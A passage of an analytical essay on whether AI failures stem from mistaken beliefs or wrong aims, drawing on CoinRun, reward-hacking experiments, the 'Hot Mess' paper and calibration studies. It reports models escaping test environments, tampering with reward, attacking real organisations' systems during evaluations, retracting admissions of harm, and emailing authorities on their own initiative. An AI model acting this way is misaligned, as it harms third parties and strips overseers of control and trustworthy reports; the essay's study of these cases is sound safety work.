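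In CoinRun, agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that first trained only with the coin at the end, then came to pursue the coin after further learning on the altered levels without reward information. But these improvements don't show whether the original problem was a wrong aim or a mistake, because more varied levels could have given the agent a new aim or taught an agent that already wanted coins where to look.

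The number of coins an agent collects is weak evidence too, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into some. In *CoinRun*, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time. The ordinary trained agent did only slightly better, perhaps just because it was better at avoiding monsters.

### Poor performance that training rewarded

Ozy Brennan argues in *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* that people are too quick to dismiss AI failures as stupidity. Suppose a military drone shoots a child. It may have aimed badly, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats, and the child was wearing one. A drone that can't aim kills only by chance, while a drone that targets hats will kill more people as its aim improves.

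Brennan applies this to language models that make things up. If training gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", then a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, so the model learns to guess rather than admit ignorance. If a wrong answer lost half a point, the same guess would score 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 on average, and the model would do better to say "I don't know". Brennan makes a similar argument about flattery, which models learn because people tend to rate agreeable answers more highly.

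This is a good reason not to conclude from a bad answer that a model couldn't have given a better one, but it is a weaker reason to conclude that the model has a wrong aim. The drone may be trying to shoot people in hats, or it may be trying to shoot soldiers and using hats to identify them. Brennan also allows that a coding model that sincerely tries to help may not understand things that are obvious to a person, such as that nobody wants it to delete their files. One reader asked why ordinary buggy software wouldn't also count as misaligned on Brennan's account.

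Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more recent experiment, in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks where it could earn reward by cheating. The model became strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models went nearly as far in the cybersecurity simulations.

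Ignorance explains this behaviour less well than it explains the CoinRun agent's. The model did many different harmful things, all of which raised its score. A false belief about where a coin is couldn't produce such a pattern. But another AI model simulated the outside world, so it is less certain that the first model would do the same on real systems.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

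Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the last test in the table into a measurement. They gave AI models the same task many times and divided the resulting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely its results spread around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

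error-incoherence = variance / error

The measure for a set of questions is the total variance across the questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same error every time, and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose the right answer is 0, and three models each answer four times.

| Model | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
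| Steady | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Erratic | −3, 3, −3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Mixed | 1, 5, 1, 5 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

The steady and erratic models both have a mean squared error of 9, but the steady model consistently errs in one direction, while the erratic model's errors average out to zero.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks were:

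- multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). Here they applied the formula to the probabilities a model gave to each option, and two other versions of the formula led to similar results.
- real software problems (SWE-bench), scored by which automated checks the model's code passed.
- questions related to AI risk, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Some had no answer options and no single right answer, so for these they measured only how much the answers varied.

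Their clearest finding is that errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Hard questions take longer, so this might only show that models are erratic on them. To check, they split the attempts at each question into the longer half and the shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

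Deliberately allowing more reasoning improved accuracy and made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4, even though attempts that happen to run long tend to be erratic. An error near the end of a long task is poor evidence by itself that the model has a wrong aim.

The findings on model size are mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed the same or fell as the models grew, but that trend was noisy. In a separate survey, one group of people rated the intelligence of animals, humans, organisations and AI models, and another rated their coherence. Those rated more intelligent were also rated less coherent. The survey is weak evidence about AI because it records only people's impressions.

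Hägele and colleagues also ran a small artificial test, in which they trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by repeatedly stepping downhill. They then let each model take steps on its own. The larger models got closer to the bottom, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it reliably.

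Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, averaged them in groups of up to 32, and found that variance was inversely proportional to group size. In the example above, averaging nine independent answers from the erratic model would cut its expected error from 9 to 1, while the steady model's error would stay at 9. Averaging is harder when an AI acts in the world, because it usually can't take an action 32 times and average the results.

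The researchers see their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about AI that steadily pursues a badly chosen goal its developers did train for.

### Why bias doesn't prove a wrong aim

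A fixed misconception also produces bias, even in a well-meaning agent. For years, doctors who wanted babies to live gave the same wrong advice about sleeping position, so nearly all of their error was bias. A model that picks the same wrong answer to a science question 30 times has most likely learned something false.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias further, into the difference between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the difference between that objective and what the developers intended. This could help developers find out whether they rewarded the wrong thing. But a model might depart from its training objective because of a false belief or a different aim, and the formula gives the same figure for both.

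Variance doesn't prove good intentions either. As one commenter on the paper observed, the best strategy in many games is to act at random, because a predictable player loses. A burglar who picks a different street every night still has the same aim. An observer will find a lot of variance in which street he visits, but almost none in whether he steals anything.

### Critics of the measurement

RobertM's *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* applies this point to the bowl experiment. The small models missed the bottom because they lacked ability, not because they had a different aim. So in RobertM's view, the larger models' lower bias is almost no evidence about whether a very capable AI would have the wrong aim.

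RobertM also objects that error-incoherence measures only the share of error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1, even though its errors would be tiny. The score wouldn't show that the model was unable to pursue a harmful goal effectively. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. An AI that was hiding its aims could give friendly answers while anyone was measuring it.

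One of the paper's authors replied and partly agreed. They accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word for whether errors repeat from one attempt to the next, which is what they had studied, and that some of their writing overstated what the results implied for alignment. The revised paper mostly uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

Another commenter defended the paper's relevance by citing CoinRun, where an agent learned a wrong aim and pursued it skilfully. If capable AIs tend to do this, their failures should be consistent, so scattered failures are some evidence that they don't. The commenter called this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems. RobertM answered that an AI with hidden aims might look erratic and friendly while being tested. This seriously limits the argument, because a wrong aim makes failures consistent only if the AI acts on it during the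 tests.

Another critic argues that the experiments don't support a conclusion about the models. For many questions, a short chain of reasoning may lead to only one or two of the answer options, while a long chain could lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. Hägele and colleagues could reply that they found the same pattern in programming, where there are no answer options. But there may also be more ways to go wrong in a long repair than in a short one, so the reply is only partly convincing. The finding could still help predict when a model will be erratic, even if it doesn't explain why.

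A third critic thinks the measure combines three different failures. A model may lose track of something important it read much earlier. It may never look for information it could easily have found. Or it may understand the situation and choose wrongly because its values are flawed. The critic suggests repeating the important information just before the model decides, to see whether it had lost track. If that doesn't help, researchers could invite the model to ask for more information. Only failures that remain after both steps would count as failures of values. The critic expected most failures on long tasks to come from losing track, but hadn't run the experiment.

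### Disasters with more than one cause

All of this assumes that a failure belongs to one agent. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, doubts this is true of many AI disasters. People often sort these disasters into misuse (the people involved wanted the bad result), misalignment (the AI wanted it and its makers didn't), and accidents (nobody in charge wanted it).

In Grace's example, Bob can buy an AI that will make his struggling business thrive. He suspects that within several hundred years such systems will control everything, but he buys it anyway. The systems eventually use all the universe's resources to keep 21st-century businesses going. Bob knowingly accepted this, so it looks like misuse. It also looks like misalignment, because the outcome fits the AI's goals but not what most people wanted. The lawmakers who left the decision to Bob may have done so by accident.

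Grace's argument counts against giving the whole disaster a single label, but each participant can still be tested separately. Such tests might show that Bob knew what he was doing, while the lawmakers would have acted differently if they had known more.

### What Anthropic's models believed about their targets

A case from 2026 also involved errors by both people and AI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a simulated network. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Two of the organisations hadn't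 noticed until Anthropic contacted them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

In July, Anthropic mostly explained this as a mistake. It wrote that the models had done what the tests asked while falsely believing that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. The company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

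Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. In a longer assessment, it said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had said. It now also blamed two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a task. It reached this view partly by changing something and rerunning the models from various points in the original records, which is close to the tests in the table.

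Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. But the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the test, so the model assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests the model was mistaken about permission, though a careful agent would have checked before attacking a system it knew to be real.

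An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It later recognised a real company and stopped, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The model always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never stopped when the statement said that the internet was simulated. In another rerun, the instructions let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, and it always did so within four turns of finding that its original target was gone. So the model seems to have had some reluctance to attack real systems, but it didn't reliably act on the evidence that they were real.

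Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case. It published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model described its surroundings as a simulation throughout. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly recognised this only about 1% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because the copies hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access, which was reasonable to trust at first, but it does show that the model could recognise the signs.

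A false belief does not seem to be the whole explanation, because evidence against it barely changed how often the model went ahead. Just before the model committed to publishing the code, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. It stopped using the same route in every rerun only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

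Anthropic also reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch.

| Model's turns between the reminder and the next action | Reruns in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This resembles the test for whether a model has lost track of something important, and the 90% figure fits that explanation. But three turns are few for a model that took nearly 1,900 actions in the original run, so forgetting probably isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic suspects the model's own recent activity gave it a kind of momentum.

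Questioning the model was less effective. When it admitted that it might be causing real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or did less only 7% of the time. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its answer would be private (27% against 13%). This is a reason to give its public statements less weight, but it doesn't show that the private ones were true.

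Nearly all of Mythos 5's errors about its surroundings favoured carrying on with the task. But Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the task they were given, or that they tried to hide what they were doing. Mythos 5 may therefore have had both a false belief and a wrong aim, because a strong drive to finish the task could have helped to produce the belief. Similarly, a dieter who badly wants cake may misread its label as sugar-free. Correcting her would help that evening, but she might misread the next label too.

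These findings come from a company studying its own products, often using other AI models to grade the answers. The reruns also began partway through, so the model may have been continuing harmful behaviour that was already in the record. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, has agreed to investigate.

Anthropic has since tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated copy of the incident. They took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models always stated that their surroundings were simulated before taking these actions. This time they were right, so the result can't show whether they would have stopped if the target had been real.

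## Will a well-meaning agent catch its mistakes before they do great harm?

One argument for judging alignment by motive was that a well-meaning agent has a reason to ask questions, accept correction, learn its limits, and hold back when unsure. Caution follows from wanting a good result, so the agent doesn't need it as a separate value. A well-meaning AI might therefore make plenty of small mistakes but catch most of the large ones.

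This hopeful argument assumes that the agent has a fair idea of how likely it is to be wrong.

### What a question is worth

Suppose an AI assistant is about to delete some files. There is a 20% chance that their owner still needs them, in which case losing them would do her 100 units of harm. Asking her first would take time and annoy her, which counts as 5 units of harm, but her answer would settle whether she needs the files. The expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20 units if the assistant goes ahead and 5 units if it asks, so asking reduces the expected harm by 15 units. The assistant should ask whenever the probability of a mistake is above 5/100, or 5%.

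Now suppose the assistant estimates the probability at 0.02. It expects to lose only 2 by going ahead, so it doesn't ask, and its owner loses 15 more on average than if it had asked. The assistant wants what she wants and has reasoned correctly from its estimate. Caring more about her wouldn't help, because a perfectly devoted assistant with the same estimate wouldn't ask either.

Some errors in the estimate do no harm. An assistant that puts the probability at 0.06 is far too confident, but it still asks. High stakes also help. If the files were worth 10,000, the assistant that puts the probability at 0.02 would expect to lose 200, and would ask. But high stakes help only if the assistant recognises them, and it won't if it mistakes the company's accounts for old holiday photographs. Rare disasters are also easy to miss. If the real chance of losing 10,000 is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss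 is 10 and a question is worth asking, but an assistant that puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 expects to lose 1 and doesn't ask.

An agent that knows it is overconfident can plan around that fault, as Professor Procrastinate could plan around his by declining the review. If its mistakes have been ten times as common as it expected, it can multiply its estimate of 0.02 by ten. Or it can follow a rule, such as always asking before it deletes something it can't restore. Asking wastes 5 whenever the files are obviously rubbish, but the rule doesn't rely on an estimate the assistant is bad at making.

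The downside of asking also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who runs several agents at once and is only sometimes free to answer them. An agent can continue work that doesn't depend on the answer, so waiting may delay it very little. But each question competes with the other agents' questions for the person's attention.

### Whether failing to check is failing to care

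Someone who has just lost her accounts may not be impressed that the assistant meant well. She might say that it would have checked if it had really cared.

Holly Smith examined this complaint in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In her example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. He thinks the treatment is correct because he hasn't read the latest issue of his medical journal, which contains a warning about it. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act", an earlier act or omission that leaves him ignorant when he later does harm. If he is to blame for that failure, his ignorance is culpable. It is harder to say whether he is also to blame for the treatment. On the account Smith develops, people are to blame for a wrong act only if it comes from a bad set of desires. The doctor wants to help the baby when he gives the oxygen, so he is to blame for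 neglecting his journal but not for the treatment. A colleague who neglected the same journal but never treated a premature baby would then be just as blameworthy as he is.

Gideon Rosen argued in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that blame of this kind is very hard to establish. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for being ignorant. He is to blame for that only if he earlier failed to take some precaution, such as reading the journal, and was to blame for that failure too. If he didn't realise he ought to read it, that failure also came from ignorance, and the same question arises about the earlier ignorance. The regress stops only at a moment when he knew what he ought to do and didn't do it. Such moments are hard to identify, even in one's own life, so Rosen concludes we should rarely be confident that anyone is to blame.

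William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that the regress can stop earlier. In his view, people are responsible for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to correct it and failed to because of vices such as laziness, arrogance or overconfidence, even if they never noticed that they were doing wrong. A doctor who never wonders whether his training is out of date may be arrogant for that very reason. This view seems closer to how people judge each other, but it leaves open how much anyone can reasonably expect of a person whose upbringing made him arrogant.

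These accounts suggest that an assistant's failure to check is only sometimes a failure to mean well. Suppose the burden of asking a question is 5 and the owner's loss if her files are lost is 100. An assistant that puts the probability of a mistake at 0.2 and still doesn't ask must be treating the loss as less than 25, because 0.2 × 25 = 5. It therefore cares about her loss less than a quarter as much as she does. If an assistant puts the probability at 0.02, not asking doesn't show that it cares less than she does. But if it reached that figure by not opening the folder, because opening it would have delayed the task, its ignorance also shows what it cares about. Claude Mythos 5 may have been ignorant in this way, since its errors about its surroundings nearly always favoured carrying on.

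### What models know about their own abilities

Whether AI systems would ask at the right moments depends partly on how well they predict their own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of nine contracts to write small programs. A model could decline any contract, and it earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its results perfectly would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

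Every model was overconfident. Like the assistant with the 0.02 estimate, the models chose roughly rationally given the probabilities they stated, but the probabilities were wrong. Theirs were too high, so they accepted contracts they should have declined. Experience helped some of them. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious without getting better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior, and its profits stayed near zero.

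Newer models have the same fault. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs, then asked a fresh copy of each model to review the result and estimate the chance that it was correct. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models answered questions and stated their confidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. They removed 13, mostly because they were already solved or had no clear answer, and compared the model's predictions for the rest with its results.

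| Study | Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 98% | about 82% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |

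The software figures are about as bad as the students' predictions in the think-aloud study of coursework. There are exceptions, such as Anthropic's Fable 5, whose accuracy in the question-answering study was close to its stated confidence, at least when the evidence was easy to find.

The conjectures make the model look worse than tasks chosen by someone else would. The model picked problems it rated as solvable, so the list favoured those whose difficulty it had underestimated. A builder who wins contracts by bidding lowest has a similar problem, since he wins most often when he has underestimated the work. But an AI that chooses its own tasks will select them the same way. Settling nine open conjectures is also a remarkable achievement, and the model's failures did no harm.

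Its estimates were still useful for comparing problems. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. A randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that can ask only a few questions could use such a ranking to decide where to ask them, but it couldn't use the stated probabilities to decide whether a question was worth 5.

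Developers can partly correct the probabilities from outside. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical adjustment made GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates match its results almost exactly. However, the model barely distinguished successes from failures when reviewing finished work (58%, on the same scale). Most of the corrected estimates would therefore be near 35%, and an agent that knows only that it fails about two times in three should ask about everything.

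More capable models may predict their own success more accurately, but the evidence is mixed. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell as ability rose among Claude models, but found no such trend among GPT or Llama models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones on command-line tasks. The large model overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small ones by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Part of the difference in overestimation arises because a model that succeeds more often has less room to overestimate. GLM-5.2 succeeded 73% of the time on the easier set of tasks, so it couldn't have overestimated its success rate there by more than 27 points.

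The timing of an agent's doubts matters too. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models research hard questions online and state their confidence at every step. Their final confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well (85%, on a scale where guessing gives 50%). Halfway through, no measure the researchers tried averaged better than 60%. The agents often changed their line of search, so their confidence at the midpoint was about an approach they would later abandon. Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. That is sensible for research, where a failed attempt wastes only time and money, but starting again doesn't undo harm the agent has already done, such as deleting files halfway through a task.

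When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewers to look for bugs instead of asking them whether the repair was correct, overconfidence fell by up to 15 points. In one case, a reviewer had given a one-line repair an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would discard the new information. The repair failed. Training can also help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small model rewarded for accurate confidence learned to tell earlier which tasks it would fail. It didn't learn to tell which attempts at the same task would fail, and most of the evidence comes from text-based games.

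### When models ask

A model that doubts itself still has to ask a useful question. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took programming and database tasks and removed three to five necessary pieces of information from each, or made them unclear. One task was to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, without a definition of "quick". The models could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only those that addressed one of the gaps.

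The four models completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 5% to 39% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. On the programming tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The GPT models mostly made confident assumptions about the missing information.

These drops exaggerate how poor the models' judgement is, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance with each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in a single attempt only 14% of the time. But real projects can also fail because of one wrong assumption. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

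Later models still seldom ask for clarification. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents used a computer on behalf of simulated users who left some of their requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the study, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. Even a reasonable question can get an answer that misleads the agent. In one case, an agent asked which year the users meant and they answered 2025 or 2026, but the site only had data for 2024, and every attempt failed.

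Evidence from ordinary use is a little more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. A model that asked at random would produce the same pattern, because longer tasks give it more chances to ask.

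### Bold action on partial information

The mistakes discussed so far come from the agent doing its task badly. A well-meaning agent can also depart from its task because it thinks something more important is at stake.

Anthropic described such behaviour in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In tests where the model had access to a command line, was told to act boldly or take initiative, and saw evidence of serious wrongdoing by the people it worked for, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one test it played an assistant at a drug company, found apparent plans to falsify safety data from a clinical trial, and wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration.

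Many people would have admired this intervention if the fraud had been real. Anthropic accepted that such intervention might be right in principle, but worried that it would go wrong when users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. A file that looks like fraud may be a training exercise, a rejected draft, or a forgery meant to get a rival investigated. An AI that sees one folder often can't ask around to find out, as a human employee could.

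Scale makes the problem worse. Suppose a model works in a million companies, 100 of which are committing fraud. It detects 99% of the frauds and wrongly accuses one in a thousand honest companies. It would then expose 99 frauds and accuse about 1,000 honest companies, so about ten out of eleven accusations would be false. Each accusation might look well founded to the copy of the model that made it.

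In the current version of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to basically rule out, for now, reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission. Anthropic accepts that such reporting could in principle be compatible with safe behaviour once Claude has exhausted other options. It rules this out for now because Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do serious damage, and society has no arrangements for AI systems that report people on their own initiative. Claude can still raise concerns with the people it is working for or refuse to continue. Anthropic admits that this may fall short of what an exemplary human professional would do.

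This rule is like always asking before deleting files, and it has the same sort of drawback. In the example, it would prevent the 1,000 false accusations but leave 99 frauds unreported, unless refusing to help brought some of them to light. The case for the rule weakens as the model gets better at recognising fraud, but someone other than the model has to measure the improvement, because a model that overestimates its judgement would drop the rule too early.

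### A friend ten times more intelligent

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah once argued that AI systems that were like his friends but superintelligent would be broadly fine. He and his friends are confused about human values, but he considers them more or less aligned with him. Gordon Worley, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. Shah asked him whether it would be good for the world if one of their friends became ten times more intelligent, or could stop time for everyone but herself and a laptop with a working internet connection.

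Worley expected the change to do more harm than good. He argued that people bumble, so most of what they do has little effect and much of it cancels out. If someone with slightly wrong ideas about how to do good became more effective, she would cause harm that her ineffectiveness now prevents. As evidence he pointed to well-intentioned dictators, whose power amplifies their mistakes. He recognised that a more intelligent person, unlike a dictator, would also foresee consequences better, but he doubted that this would fully offset the danger.

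Shah asked for examples and predicted that he would object either that the dictators hadn't meant well or that they had lacked the power to impose their decisions. Worley offered Joseph Stalin's collectivisation of farming, the closing of Japan under the shogun Tokugawa Iemitsu, and Hugo Chávez's nationalisation of Venezuelan industries. The historical record supports some of these examples better than others.

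- **Stalin** is a poor example of good intentions. Collectivisation was partly meant to raise output, but it was also a way to take grain from the peasants to pay for industry, and he set out to destroy the better-off peasants as a class. The famine of 1932–33 killed at least five million people. Reports of starvation reached him, yet the state went on exporting grain, and in January 1933 he ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban region in search of food. Historians disagree about whether he intended the deaths, but he clearly knew about the hunger.
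- **Iemitsu** wanted to suppress Christianity and to keep regional lords from growing rich and strong through foreign trade, so the policy was largely about holding power. Japan also kept trading with the Dutch, China, Korea and the Ryukyu kingdom. His government persecuted Christians brutally, but the two centuries that followed were unusually peaceful, and it isn't obvious that closing the country did more harm than good.
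- **Chávez** fits better, though he won elections and calling him a dictator is disputed. He spent oil money on the poor, and poverty fell during the oil boom. Many of the firms he nationalised did badly, and after a strike he dismissed over 18,000 employees of the state oil company, which lost much of its expertise. The economy collapsed after his death in 2013, when oil prices fell, and later American sanctions made matters worse, so nationalisation is only part of the explanation.

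Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward is stronger evidence for Worley than any of these. Mao apparently wanted harvests to grow, but the campaign led to a famine that killed tens of millions. Local officials reported imaginary harvests because they were afraid to admit failure. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao dismissed him and pressed on, whereas a less powerful leader would have had to listen.

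But Mao had more power than other people, not more intelligence, so his case doesn't show what would happen to Shah's friend, who can stop time. She could catch her mistakes much more easily than Mao could, because she can spend a year checking a plan while almost no time passes for everyone else. She would do this only if she suspected she might be wrong.

Shah also asked whether Worley would make his friends ten times less intelligent, since it would be very surprising if people were now at exactly the right level. Worley accepted much of this. He thought humanity would be safer from itself if it were less intelligent, as chimpanzees are in no danger of wiping themselves out. His view is consistent. He set aside outside threats such as asteroids, but he also left out diseases, famines and other dangers that intelligence has helped people control.

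Shah thought a well-meaning superintelligence could make mistakes, even ones that did more harm than good, but that it would be beneficial overall and was pretty unlikely to make a mistake catastrophic enough to end humanity's prospects. Neither he nor Worley offered a way to estimate how likely such a mistake would be. Shah complained, fairly, that Worley mostly asserted that small errors in an AI's values would grow under powerful optimisation. But Shah's confidence depends on a similar assumption, that an AI's judgement would improve along with its power.

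### Whether a confused AI could become powerful

Richard Loosemore, a critic of the standard arguments about AI risk, considered an AI that is told to maximise human pleasure and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. He argued that an AI this confused about what people mean would be confused about much else, including how to keep its own circuits from burning out, so it would never become powerful enough to be dangerous.

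Rob Bensinger replied in 2013 that the AI might understand that nobody wanted the drip and carry on anyway, because its programmers had made it care about a chemical state and not about what they meant. By the time it was intelligent enough to explain their error to them, it would already have the wrong goal. Asking it to adopt the right one wouldn't help unless it already cared about doing what they meant. Becoming more intelligent also needn't make it better to people, because intelligence helps with almost any goal and being good to people helps with few.

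Loosemore later objected that such a machine would be incoherent, because it would go ahead with its plan despite knowing of massive evidence that the plan was inconsistent with the purpose of its goal. He thought a system that reasoned like this would make so many blunders during its development that it would never outwit anyone. But the evidence shows only that the plan is inconsistent with what the programmers wanted. If the AI's own goal is the chemical state, the plan serves that goal, so following it is not a blunder by the AI's standards.

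Bensinger's reply is convincing about an AI with a wrong aim. It applies much less to an AI that really wants what people want, because such an AI would change its plan once it understood them. Loosemore's argument is serious for that kind of AI, but it seems that a system can become powerful while remaining badly mistaken about something important. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved theorems that no mathematician had proved, yet its prediction of how many it would prove was off by about fifty percentage points. Its skill at mathematics didn't give it an accurate view of its own limits, perhaps because its training didn't penalize the mistake. Bensinger himself thought that most people would turn out to be unintentionally unfriendly if they had unlimited power.

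Loosemore's argument works best for errors that would make a system work poorly early on, since developers have commercial reasons to correct those. An error that matters only in rare or novel situations can go uncorrected until the system is very capable.

### Harder tasks for better systems

The essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* argues that mistakes may persist as systems improve, because capable systems keep attempting tasks at the edge of their ability. Once a system can reliably write a short program, people ask it to run a company's software, and after that perhaps a power grid. *The Hot Mess of AI* also reports that larger models' errors became no more consistent on the hardest questions.

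Suppose a system fails at 10% of its tasks, and each failure causes a loss of 1, so the expected loss is 0.1 per task. A better system fails at only 5%, but its owner trusts it with tasks where each failure causes a loss of 10. Its expected loss is 0.5 per task, five times as high, even though it fails half as often. The better system may still be worth using, because success on the larger tasks is also worth more. But that reasoning doesn't hold for irrecoverable losses, because no later success can make up for them.

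A system doesn't have to attempt everything it might be able to do, and failing at a hard task needn't be dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed to settle 78 conjectures, and those failures did no harm. The argument therefore shows that mistakes will continue, but not that they will be catastrophic. A well-meaning system could limit itself to tasks where failure does little harm, or leave a wide margin for error on the others. To do so, it needs to know the limits of its ability, and its owners may ignore the margin under competitive pressure even if the system recommends one.

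### Many well-meaning agents

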